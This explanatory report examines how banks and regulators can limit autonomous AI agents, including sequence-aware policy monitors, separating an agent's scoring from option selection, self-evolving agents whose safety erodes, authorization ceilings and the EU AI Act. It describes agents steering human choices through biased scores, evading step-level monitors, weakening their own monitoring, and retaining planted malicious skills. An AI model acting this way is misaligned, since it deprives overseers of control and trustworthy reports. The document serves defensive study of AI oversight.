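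These three factors correspond closely to Ghanem's consequence, reversibility and time-criticality. They omit an independent check and exposure to attackers. This omission may matter little for a routine request from a colleague, but it would matter for a password reset, because a criminal can pose as an employee. A reset seems minor and is easy to reverse, yet the criminal may need only a few minutes of access.

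### Ten tickets out of 1,602

The Swift Group, an American company, has used limits of this kind in software development. *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a system that manages about 1,602 work items for an application of nearly 1.3 million lines of code. The company tracks these items as tickets in a program called Jira.

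Seven scheduled processes collect requests, examine the code, sort the tickets, make changes, monitor operations, test the results, and compare the documentation with the code. A language model works within them, subject to several limits:

1. Each ticket gets a score for how well it matches a known item. At 0.83 or above, the system may act alone if the ticket also belongs to a pre-approved family. Between 0.50 and 0.83, a person reviews it. Below 0.50, the system sends the ticket back for fresh processing.
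2. About 120 plans specify the permitted actions, the conditions that must hold first, the tests to pass, and when to involve a person.
3. The system makes changes in a separate copy of the code, which it can discard.
4. Changes of more than 200 lines always go to a person.
5. A separate process tests each change, on the principle that whoever carries out the work may not audit it.

The company let the system complete only one family of tickets by itself, a group of ten security tickets that made up 0.6% of the backlog. Calboreanu classifies six of them as autonomous, two as manual, and two as closed by a policy decision. But in two of the six autonomous tickets, a person edited the code while the system handled dispatch, monitoring and verification. Only four tickets, about one in 400 of the backlog, went through without a human code change.

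Those four needed only existing tools and output that a program could interpret by fixed rules, so they had the independent, deterministic checks that Ghanem wants. The manual tickets required judgement about the software's architecture.

The score in the first limit combines two measures of text similarity, so it estimates whether the system has matched a ticket to the right item, not whether the proposed change is safe. A request to delete a database could match its ticket perfectly. The main safeguards are the approved families, the fixed plans and the tests.

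Calboreanu reports that all 152 runs in the first evaluation succeeded, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.6% to 100%. A run counted as successful if it did not end in an unrecoverable state, which is a lower standard than making correct changes. The study covers one company with no control group, and ten tickets are too few to estimate how often autonomous fixes go wrong. But it shows that a company can connect an agent to its entire backlog while letting it finish only a tiny part alone. Expanding that part requires an explicit policy change, an updated plan and a new analysis of possible failures.

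### Permitted steps and forbidden sequences

All these schemes assess one action or one type of action at a time. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that this misses violations that only exist across several steps. In their simplest example, an agent reads a database and then sends an email to an outside address. Each step is allowed on its own, but together they may leak confidential data.

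Ordinary access control checks only who is acting and what type of action it is, so it cannot distinguish the harmless email from the harmful one. Removing the agent's access to email would prevent the leak, but it would also block every legitimate message. Instructing the model not to leak information makes a leak less likely but does not prevent it.

Kaptein and colleagues instead evaluate each proposed step together with everything that came before it. A step *s* consists of a type, an input and an output, and after *i* steps the agent's path is *P*ᵢ = (*s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ). Before the agent takes a new step *s*\*, each policy *j* produces a number from 0 to 1:

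*π*ⱼ(*A*, *P*ᵢ, *s*\*, *Σ*).

Here *A* identifies the agent, and *Σ* is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The number is meant to be the probability that the new step would violate the policy. The calculation must be deterministic, so that an auditor who repeats it gets the same answer.

Suppose the bank rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 10, with customer records at 8. One policy could score any external email by dividing the highest rating among the data the agent has read so far by 10. An email sent before the agent reads any data would score 0, while the same email sent after it reads customer records would score 0.8. Depending on the bank's settings, the software could allow the email, pause for a person's approval, or end the task.

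The same method would catch a split payment. If the bank allows at most 10,000 euros per recipient per day, two releases of 6,000 euros to the same recipient on one day are each within the limit. A policy that adds up the payments in the agent's path stops the second. If two agents each release one of the payments, neither agent's path contains both, so the bank needs the shared record to detect the breach.

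Human approval has the same weakness as other checks on a single step. By the time the agent asks, it may already have committed a violation, or its request may be misleading because of a series of harmless-looking steps that came before. Kaptein and colleagues would use policies to decide when to ask a person and which earlier steps to show them. In the email example, the employee would see the text of the message and learn that the agent had just read customer records.

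Combining many policies creates a difficulty of its own. The proposed total score is

*v*ᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *π*ⱼ),

which is the chance of at least one violation if the policies are independent. With 20 policies that each give a score of 0.05, the total is 0.64. The software might then block an action to which no single policy objects. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend running new policies in a mode that only records their scores before letting them stop anything. They also set the goal as getting the most useful work done within a fixed budget for expected violations, since blocking every task would reduce violations to zero and make the agents worthless.

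The examples are enough to establish that some rules need a memory of earlier steps. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, however, so it is unknown how well the full scheme works. Two of them work at Kyvvu, a company developing such a system. Its scores currently indicate how serious a concern is and are not measured probabilities.

Agents can also get round the scheme. If an agent writes a script and runs it as a single step, a policy cannot detect a violation inside the script unless the software breaks the script down further. An agent could also learn to keep each step's score low while working towards a forbidden result. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that current agents did not plan around their controls. OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents had weakened safety monitoring makes that assumption riskier.

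### When the agent chooses the options

*Towards Selection as Power*, by two researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, uses the term "selection power" for an agent's ability to influence a person's decision by determining which options exist, which ones the person sees, or how to present them. The researchers argue that in regulated work with irreversible actions, this power is often a greater risk than poor reasoning or wrong goals.

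Suppose the bank lets its agent recommend three of twelve possible responses to a suspected fraud, and an employee chooses one. The agent never recommends calling the customer, because calls are slow. All three recommendations comply with the bank's rules, the agent explains each one, and the log is complete. But the employee cannot choose to call the customer, which would have worked best. The researchers call this "cosmetic alignment", meaning a system passes every procedural check while steering results away from what the organisation wanted.

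Their remedy separates the agent's reasoning from the selection of options:

1. A fixed program outside the agent's control generates a broad set of candidates.
2. The agent scores the candidates and writes reasons for and against each, but cannot add or remove any.
3. Another program removes candidates that break the rules, keeps a variety of types, and makes the final selection partly by lottery. Nobody reveals the random numbers until the agent has finished scoring.
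4. A final check blocks the output if required disclosures or counterarguments are missing, and puts the options in random order.

The researchers tested this design on 15 tasks in fraud detection, payments monitoring and business reviews. They simulated five ways an agent might try to promote a favoured candidate, then repeated the tests with individual safeguards removed or altered.

With all the safeguards in place, 45.3% of the attacks biased the options presented without triggering a block. Removing the rule that enforces variety raised this to 57.3%. Across all the configurations, exaggerating the differences between scores succeeded 83.3% of the time, and placing every score just above the cut-off 74.8% of the time. Slanted explanations succeeded in 30% of runs, while attempts to influence the order never did. Two very strict configurations stopped every attack, but only because they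 blocked all output.

The design also left selection heavily concentrated. The researchers' index subtracts an even share from the most favoured candidate's chance of appearing. It averaged 0.814 with all the safeguards in place, so the favourite must have appeared more than 81% of the time on average. The researchers argue that the design achieved its aim because an agent could no longer guarantee the result. That may be of little benefit to a bank if the same result still occurs about four times in five.

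The test is better evidence for the problem than for the remedy. It shows that an agent can keep considerable influence through its scores even when it can no longer pick the options. But the researchers did not compare their design with an ordinary system that lacked all the safeguards, so the results do not show how much the design helped. They also did not test attacks in which the agent leaves out an option, because their design makes those impossible. Finally, they measured which options appeared, but not what people then chose.

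The Swedish mammography trial limited selection power more simply by having a radiologist read every scan, whatever score the AI gave it. The bank could likewise show its employee all twelve responses, with the agent's three recommendations marked. The full list of payments may be too long for this, so the bank could add a random sample that the agent has no part in choosing.

### Evidence that would favour one answer

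Records of real incidents could show whether limits on single actions are enough. Researchers would replay each incident under two sets of rules, one that covers only individual actions and one that also considers the sequence of actions, and count the harmful outcomes each set would have prevented. They would also replay ordinary work to see how much of it each set would block. A rule against deleting production data would have been enough to prevent the PocketOS deletion. If most grave incidents are like that, the bank should spend its effort on permissions and backups. If many consist of steps that were each permitted, it also needs rules about sequences of actions.

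Several teams could test Ghanem's criteria by independently classifying the same actions. If one team puts a release at L1 and another at L3, the criteria give the bank little guidance. If the teams agree, the bank can follow the actions over time and compare the losses at each level. Serious losses from actions classified as reversible and low in consequence would support requiring a person to approve more of them, provided that approval would have caught the errors.

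Selection power is easier to test. The bank could randomly assign employees to see either the agent's shortlist or all the available responses, then compare how much fraud each group stops. If employees with the full list stop more, that would support the Santander researchers, while equal results would suggest that the agent's selection does little harm in this job.

Measurement is least useful for the gravest errors, because they are rare. If the bank audits 3,000 unchecked releases and finds no fraud, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. That rate may be acceptable when each payment is small and staff can cancel it. It would be far too high for a system that warns of missile attacks, and nobody could run one unchecked to collect better figures. The case for keeping a person in control of such a system has to rest on how bad a single failure would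 be.

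## Which changes an agent may make to itself

When a bank approves a payments agent in January, it approves a particular combination of model, prompt, tools, saved notes and settings. By June, the agent may have saved hundreds of notes, raised its risk threshold and written a new tool for looking up suppliers. It still has the same name and credentials, but nobody at the bank has evaluated the combination that now releases payments.

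*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how one configuration of an agent can use permission that someone gave to another. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that a user has authorised to diagnose a failing test. The agent saves text from an untrusted tool as a general rule and replaces its local test routine with one that contacts a network. If the original permission still stands, the changed agent inherits access to the code, the network and the credentials, although the user evaluated only the earlier version.

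Permission can also become outdated while the agent stays the same. A coding agent that moves from testing software to deploying it can do much more damage. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* adds that a service the agent relies on may degrade, or a security control may fail. Persistent revision is harder to supervise than these cases because the agent makes the changes itself, may make many a day, and may alter the parts that someone would need to inspect.

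### When an agent counts as self-evolving

Researchers call agents that keep improving themselves "self-evolving". Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey, set three conditions, all of which an agent must meet:

- **Directed optimisation:** some signal of success, such as a reward, a written critique or an outcome, guides the changes. An agent that simply saves every conversation does not qualify.
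- **Cross-session persistence:** the changes outlast the session and affect later behaviour.
- **Autonomous control:** the agent decides when to change and what to change, without a person approving each step. People may still set outer limits.

The payments agent meets all three conditions if it adjusts its threshold in response to fraud reports and keeps the new figure. If staff must approve each adjustment, the agent fails the third condition, although its revisions still persist.

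*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) uses a narrower definition. Once the agent starts, no person may intervene in its goals, actions, feedback or updates. The agent must learn from experience that its current version generates, its updates must last, and the cycle must repeat. The agent must also run part of the cycle itself, by choosing its goals, judging its results or writing its updates. The payments agent would probably not qualify while staff confirm which payments were fraudulent, because they are supplying feedback.

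### What can change, and who can see it

Self-evolving agents can change six main parts of themselves. The table applies them to the bank. Its entries on instructions, memory and weights draw on *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026), which compares how visible and reversible such changes are.

| Part | Example at the bank | What staff can see | How staff can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A new prompt line, "when in doubt, release" | The exact wording | Restore the old file |
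| Memory | A note that a supplier's invoices are always genuine | The note, but not how strongly it will affect later decisions | Delete the note, then look for anything the agent based on it |
| Tools and skills | A new program for looking up suppliers | The code, though some flaws appear only in use | Remove it, unless other tools depend on it |
| Workflow | Assessing each payment three times and keeping one answer | The steps, but not always their combined effect | Restore the old sequence |
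| Code | A rewritten screening rule | The differences from the old code, and test results | Restore the old code, if it can still read the data |
| Weights | Further training on the agent's own decisions | Only how the model behaves in tests | Restore a saved copy, losing everything learned since |

Lin and colleagues write that edits to text are reversible, whereas nobody can precisely roll back a weight change. A bank that saved the old weights can in fact restore them exactly, but it cannot reliably remove one bad lesson and keep the good ones, because training spreads each lesson across a very large set of numbers.

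Tallam combines these considerations in a score for how hard a part is to govern:

*g* = *μ* × *c* × (1 − *r*) ÷ (*o* + 0.05),

where *μ* is how often the part changes, *c* how strongly it affects later behaviour, *r* how reversible it is and *o* how visible it is. Each runs from 0 to 1. With Tallam's example values, an agent's written description of itself scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. The self-description changes most often, but anyone can read it and restore it.

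Tallam's values are illustrative, not measured. The order of the top two is fragile, since halving the rate at which weights change would lower the weights' score to 0.45, below memory's. The formula is still a useful reminder that a bank should not base how closely it watches each part on how often that part changes.

If an agent can redesign its own workflow, any fraud check the bank builds into that workflow is one more step the agent can alter to improve its results. Lin and colleagues consider this the most dangerous kind of change because it can disable the mechanisms that would detect other changes.

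### The ratchet

Suppose the bank adds "when in doubt, release" to the prompt for a month and then removes it. The agent may still have a month of saved notes in which releasing doubtful payments went well. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem. The longer people wait to reverse a change, the more it has spread to other parts of the agent.

Tallam tested the idea with GPT-4.1-mini on five ambiguous tasks, including handling a suspicious payment and deploying an urgent software fix. The original instructions were to reason carefully and acknowledge uncertainty, while the edited ones were to give short, decisive answers with few caveats. During a training phase, users repeatedly expressed a preference for speed and confidence, and the system selected which of these interactions to store. A second model, GPT-4.1, then scored the answers.

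| Condition | Strength of the decisive style | Match with the current instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited instructions, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited instructions and memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original instructions restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the agent's decisiveness score by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after Tallam restored the original instructions. The instructions again called for caution, but the agent's answers no longer matched them.

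Tallam's experiment was small and lacked an important comparison with an agent that stored the same memories but kept its original instructions throughout. Those memories recorded users asking for speed, so they might have made the agent more decisive even if nobody had edited its instructions.

A follow-up tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, with a fixed memory of 50 generic technical questions and answers. Tallam measured how far each answer's meaning moved from the original agent's answer. After the original instructions were restored, the answers were still, on average, 78% as far from the original agent's as before for GPT-4o-mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But almost any extra text can change a model's answers, and Tallam acknowledges that the pilot could not separate this effect from a lasting influence of the edit. The two experiments give the bank good reason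 to restore notes and prompt together, though they do not yet establish how strong the ratchet is.

### Evidence that safety erodes

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured safety before and after agents changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow. The table gives three of the results.

| System | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Weights | Unsafe completions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
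| SE-Agent | Memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| AFlow | Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |

SEAgent operates a computer through its screen. It finds the steps at which it recently failed, sets itself tasks that target those failures, and trains on them. Researchers tested it on risky computer tasks before and after this training. Afterward, it completed more tasks unsafely, stopped refusing harmful instructions that it had refused before, and began clicking on phishing sites that it had previously avoided. Greater skill could explain some of the rise in unsafe completions, because a better agent finishes more tasks of every kind, but it does not explain the other two changes.

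SE-Agent, an unrelated coding system with a similar name, did not change its model's weights. It worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned from them. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused far fewer harmful requests, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

AFlow produced a workflow that looked harmless but could favour harmful answers. It generated three answers and selected one, and the selection step favoured detailed answers. For a request to write malicious software, the most detailed answer could also be the most harmful.

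The tools that agents built caused a different problem. The researchers gave agents a harmless task for which they might build a tool, then a similar task with a hidden security risk. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack archive files and later use it on an archive designed to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks.

An agent's safety can erode gradually or suddenly. Models that trained on coding tasks they had invented became steadily less safe over 200 training steps. A simulated customer service agent with a growing memory stayed stable for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. A bank that tested its agent once a month could catch a gradual decline early but might not discover a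 sudden one until after weeks of bad payments.

Useful skills can make an agent more dangerous even when they contain nothing harmful. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five models written procedures for ordinary work, then tested the models on harmless and harmful requests. Across three benchmarks, the skills raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the share of harmful requests on which an agent took an unsafe action by the same amount, from about 43% to 53%. Randomly chosen skills left that share at about 43%, so the increase depended on the skills being relevant to the request.

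The researchers also compared individual runs. Of the 151 that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of the 165 unsafe runs became safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent took an unsafe action but failed to achieve the harmful goal, so a test that counted only completed harm would have missed them.

An editing model revised the skills over 100 rounds, and the researchers kept revisions that did well on harmless tasks. Success on those tasks rose by 9.6 points, but the rate of unsafe actions also rose, by 4.9 points.

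*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when some of an agent's past work was malicious. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up an automatic step that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup on a new copy of the project, and the agent follows the saved skill and leaks the files.

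The researchers ran 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods through sequences that alternated malicious and harmless tasks. They then cleared everything except the saved skills and gave each agent three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm during those harmless tasks. The researchers had chosen the tasks because they could expose this failure, and every agent ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. The results therefore show how harm can persist, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

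### A list of permitted changes

The simplest rule is to specify which parts an agent may change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) calls these limits modification boundaries. The paper's coding agent may propose new skills, but it may not edit the security tests or expand its own permissions. The bank could let its agent set the threshold anywhere from 35 to 45 and save notes about suppliers, while denying it write access to the screening rule, the payment limit and the logs. Medical device regulators similarly approve some changes in advance.

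This works well for a number with a fixed range, because an ordinary program can reject a threshold of 46. It works less well for text, because "treat invoices from existing suppliers as genuine" would count as a permitted note. Prompts open the same loophole in Tan's levels. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the agents were likewise meant to save skills. Gong and colleagues would therefore also restrict which information can enter memory, by recording where each item came from and keeping untrusted content from becoming a lasting instruction.

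*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) describes an experiment in which two Santander researchers let a multi-agent system revise its own decision rule once. Six AI modules first assessed six technical designs using a rule that AI agents had written. The system then revised the rule, subject to outside validation and constraints it could not alter. The number of accepted designs rose from two to three, and the constraints held.

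That is evidence that such a change is feasible, but the researchers make no claims about what would happen over many revisions. Accepting more designs is also not always an improvement, since a payments agent could raise its own acceptance rate by releasing more fraudulent payments.

### Approval that the change cannot affect

Gong and colleagues extend separation of duties to lasting changes. If a change affects the approval process, someone or something that the change cannot modify or replace must approve it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission to do so.

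Several approvers may be less independent than they look. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a modified agent that gets approval from several certifiers that have different names but are all controlled by the agent. Zhu and Wang would count approvals by who controls the certifier, so this agent would have none.

The approver also has to test proposals for safety, not just performance. Gong and colleagues give the example of two equally common proposals, one that leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another that does so 30% of the time. If the approver always chooses the second because it performs better on ordinary tasks, selection alone raises the average rate of harmful actions from 20% to 30%. This may be why skills became less safe when Zhang, Shen and their team selected revisions only for performance on harmless tasks.

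Checks on lasting changes vary greatly in quality. Mao and colleagues built one that works both when an agent writes a skill and when it later searches for one. During writing, a critic looks for risky passages, and another component may delete or narrow them but may never add text. During search, the system ranks skills by usefulness and risk and retires any that repeatedly lead to harm. In new sessions with one agent, OpenClaw, this reduced harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also made the agent less useful because some repairs removed steps that later tasks needed. A variant that first tested each repair on harmless tasks lost only 1.3 points of usefulness and still cut harm by 16.0 points.

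Lin and colleagues found a much weaker gate in Hermes, an open-source agent that saves its own skills. They tried to plant 40 malicious instructions through its learning process. All 40 persisted, and Hermes's security scanner blocked only one attack. A bank therefore needs to test a gate against deliberate attacks before relying on it.

It can also check what the changed agent does. In Zhang and colleagues' skill experiments, a guard that examined each tool call before execution reduced unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Those reductions were larger than the increases the skills had caused, and the agents kept some of their gains on harmless tasks. Such a guard can block a bad action without tracing it to the note or skill that led to it, but it has to identify the action as bad, which is difficult when a fraudulent payment looks like an ordinary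 one.

### Credentials that lapse after a change

The bank could make the agent's credentials expire whenever its configuration changes. Surapani and colleagues discuss this as a way to limit permission to the version that someone approved. One method is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the agent's files, and accept the credentials only while the hash matches that of the approved version.

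Zhang and Zhang compare two versions of the rule. A fingerprint of the agent's entire state detects every recorded change, but it would stop the payments agent whenever the agent corrected a spelling mistake in a note. If staff had to renew the credential each time, they would probably start approving renewals without looking. A credential tied only to the list of tools would cause fewer interruptions but would miss a new prompt, a new memory or a weakened approval rule. It could even miss a changed tool, because a remote service can change what it does while keeping the same name and description.

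Their alternative is to list in advance the kinds of change that leave a permission in force. The bank might decide that the permission stays in force when the agent adds supplier notes but lapses after a change of model, a new tool or an edit to the prompt. If the agent makes a change that isn't on the list, the system suspends the permission before the agent's next consequential action, even if that action would be harmless. The rule depends on classifying changes correctly. If a monitor treated "existing suppliers are always genuine" as an ordinary note, the permission would stay in force.

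### Authority under a fixed ceiling

Many companies expect to give agents more freedom as they prove themselves. Zhang and Zhang accept this on condition that a limit exists which no performance can move. When someone grants the permission, they set a ceiling *B*, the complete set of effects that the agent may ever have under it. If the agent later requests the authority *P*′, it receives at most

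*P* = *P*′ ∩ *B*,

the part of the request that lies inside the ceiling. The system can always reduce the agent's authority. To increase it, the agent must meet conditions that the grant specified in advance, and only a new grant from the user can change *B*.

The bank could start the agent at 2,000 euros per payment, with a ceiling of 10,000. After three months without a confirmed fraud, it might allow 5,000. Even if the agent's record then seemed to justify 15,000, its limit could not exceed 10,000. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* also lets an agent's authority shrink when the evidence for it weakens, and recover later, under a ceiling that the agent's principal declares.

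Zhang and Zhang prove that no series of changes to the agent can take its effects beyond the ceiling, *B*. The system allows an action only if its requested effects lie within *P*, which always lies within *B*. If the real effects never exceed the requested ones, they lie within *B* too. The proof requires every consequential action to pass through a monitor that the agent cannot alter, and the monitor must correctly identify what each action does. The proof would not hold for a tool that is labeled as reading a record but also sends a payment.

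The ceiling matters because an agent can influence its own record. The payments agent could avoid fraud for three months by releasing only payments to long-standing suppliers, which would reveal little about how it handles new suppliers. An independent test would be better evidence for a promotion, but the ceiling limits the damage even if the record misleads the bank.

That damage could still be large. With a daily ceiling of 200,000 euros, a badly changed agent could send that much to fraudsters every day without breaking the rule. Zhang and Zhang say choosing the ceiling remains a difficult policy decision, and they have not yet measured how often their scheme would interrupt useful work.

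### Versions, copies and rollback

A limit on one agent is not enough if the agent can copy itself. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two modified successors. Each successor looks acceptable on its own, but if both inherit the original permission, they can spend 200 units together. Zhu and Wang would keep a central ledger outside the agents' control and divide the unspent budget between the successors.

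Rollback creates a similar loophole. Suppose the agent has released 150,000 of its daily limit of 200,000 euros by noon, and the bank then restores the morning's version because of a bug. If the old permission comes back with the old code, the agent can release another 200,000. Under Zhu and Wang's scheme, the restored agent counts as a new version with 50,000 left. Permissions the bank has withdrawn stay withdrawn for that version and all its descendants, including copies that were offline at the time.

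Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 authorisation decisions, each in two implementations, and all 64 results matched what the rules required. The prototype also worked with a modified agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code. These tests check that the ledger follows its rules, but not whether a new version of an agent behaves well. The prototype also does not verify who is sending it a request.

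Restoring safe behaviour is harder than restoring permissions. Gong and colleagues point out that deleting an unsafe note does not remove any skills the agent derived from it. The bank would need a record linking each skill to its sources, so staff could quarantine and retest everything that depended on the note. Restoring a complete snapshot is more reliable and avoids the partial rollback in Tallam's experiment, but it also erases useful lessons the agent has learned since the snapshot. Neither method recovers money that has left the bank, which also limits Tan's argument for keeping a fallback.

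### Whether to bar changes to weights

A cautious bank might let its agent update notes and skills but forbid it to retrain its own model. Tallam and Lin et al. do not call for such a ban, but they supply much of the case for one. Staff can read a note and delete it, but after a change to the weights they can only test the model's behaviour, and the change may affect unrelated tasks. Tallam adds that changing an agent's instructions alters what the model reads, while changing its weights alters how it interprets everything it reads.

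Self-training also calls for caution because the damage may be hard to prevent or repair. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, it made models less safe even when the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful, so inspecting the material would not have prevented the decline. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

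Gong and colleagues are more permissive. They would match safeguards to the scope, persistence and possible spread of each change, without trying to prevent self-improvement. Under their approach, an agent could propose new weights, and an independent authority could test them in isolation, compare them with the old ones and keep a saved copy. Tan would also let an AI rewrite code, as long as every revision passes verification.

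A ban on weight changes would also leave serious risks in place. SE-Agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% through memory alone, and telling it to treat its memories only as references raised the rate to just 66.9%. Every combination that Mao and colleagues tested saved unsafe skills. Notes may also be harder to supervise than weight changes, because an agent can save hundreds of notes in a week, while retraining usually produces a distinct new version that somebody can test before using it.

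The disagreement is about how much tests can reveal. If tests reliably detected lost refusals and other dangerous changes, it would matter less that nobody can read the weights. Current tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances, which matters most where errors are grave. For the payments agent, it is sensible to allow no retraining while it is in service and to treat any retrained model as a new system that needs fresh approval. Changes to notes and skills that can influence a release also need to be checked before they take effect. Tallam advises reviewing changes at the pace of the deepest part that is still changing, so an agent that saves notes every hour needs more than an annual audit.

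### Safety over many cycles

No one yet knows whether a loop without human input can preserve a safety property over many cycles. The answer may depend on the property. A limit on total payments can stay in force through any number of revisions if a monitor outside the loop enforces it and Zhang and Zhang's assumptions hold. A person still has to set the limit, but nobody has to approve each later change. A behavioural property, such as recognising a new kind of fraud or refusing a harmful request, depends on the parts the agent is changing.

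Testing each change separately may not be enough. Suppose the bank's screening rule has a threshold of 40, and a fraudulent payment scores 48, including 5 points for the age of the recipient's account. The payment stays on hold if the agent raises the threshold to 45. It also stays on hold if the agent instead drops account age from the score, which lowers the score to 43. But if the agent makes both changes, 43 is below the new threshold and the payment is released. Gong and colleagues list this problem of combined updates as unsolved, especially when memory, weights, tools and permissions all change together.

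Small risks also add up. If each update had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of breaking a safety property without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 updates would be about 63%. An agent that revised itself every hour would make 1,000 updates in about six weeks. Better checks before each update would lower the risk per update, but that risk may not stay constant if the agent can also revise the checks.

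The experiments so far have been short. SE-Agent went through three rounds, the skill-refinement study ran for 100 steps, and the longest self-training test lasted 200. Gong and colleagues propose starting two identical agents, letting one revise itself while freezing the other, and giving both the same safety tests. Researchers could run this comparison for thousands of cycles, using tests that neither the agent nor its gate had seen. They would also have to keep looking for new kinds of failure, because an agent can still pass an old test after learning a dangerous shortcut that the test does not cover.

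## How existing law limits unchecked decisions

Lawmakers and regulators had to answer some of these questions before companies began using AI agents. The US military adopted a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted fully automated decisions about people since 2018. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some changes to medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. The EU's AI Act is newer and covers many more uses. All of these rules are binding, unlike Singapore's voluntary framework, though the weapons policy is an internal Department of Defense order rather than a statute.

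### Autonomy in the AI Act

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A recital, an explanatory note in the law, describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. This is autonomy in the sense of acting without the user, but the Act does not divide it into levels, so the bank's payments agent is an AI system whether it asks the employee before every release or never asks her.

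The definition adds that a system may show "adaptiveness after deployment", which the recital explains as an ability to learn, and so change, while in use. The Act therefore treats a system's ability to change itself as separate from its ability to act alone, and a system that never changes can still be an AI system.

The EU's AI Act does not mention AI agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them, but it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. It also says that a model's level of autonomy and use of tools can help decide whether it poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer.

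Most of the Act's strict duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that status depends on what a system is for, not on how independently it works. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, which are not strictly binding. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or vehicles, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring and credit scoring. Under the draft, software that assesses people for a mortgage is high-risk, but stock trading and premium credit cards are not essential services and fall outside the credit category.

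According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but adding that oversight does not remove a system's high-risk status. Connected agents are also assessed as a whole under the draft, so a lender could not escape the rules by having one agent collect an applicant's records, another calculate a score and a third write the recommendation.

They probably wouldn't apply to the payments agent, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. If the bank used the same agent to assess people for mortgages, the agent would become high-risk, even if an employee approved every loan.

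The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed purposes, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

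- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate provision, Article 26, requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

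For most high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that somebody be able to intervene, but it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A lender's software could refuse loans by itself if trained staff could monitor it, overrule it and shut it down. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. It requires external validation of each match by two competent people, who must separately confirm it before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

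### Systems that keep learning

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A lender's scoring model could therefore retrain every month on new repayment records, within limits set at the start, without a new assessment. If the provider later added applicants' social media posts as a data source, the model would probably need a new assessment.

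Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. For example, if a model rejects every loan applicant from a certain district, it gets no data on which of them would have repaid. Providers must reduce the risk that such biased outputs shape the system's later behaviour.

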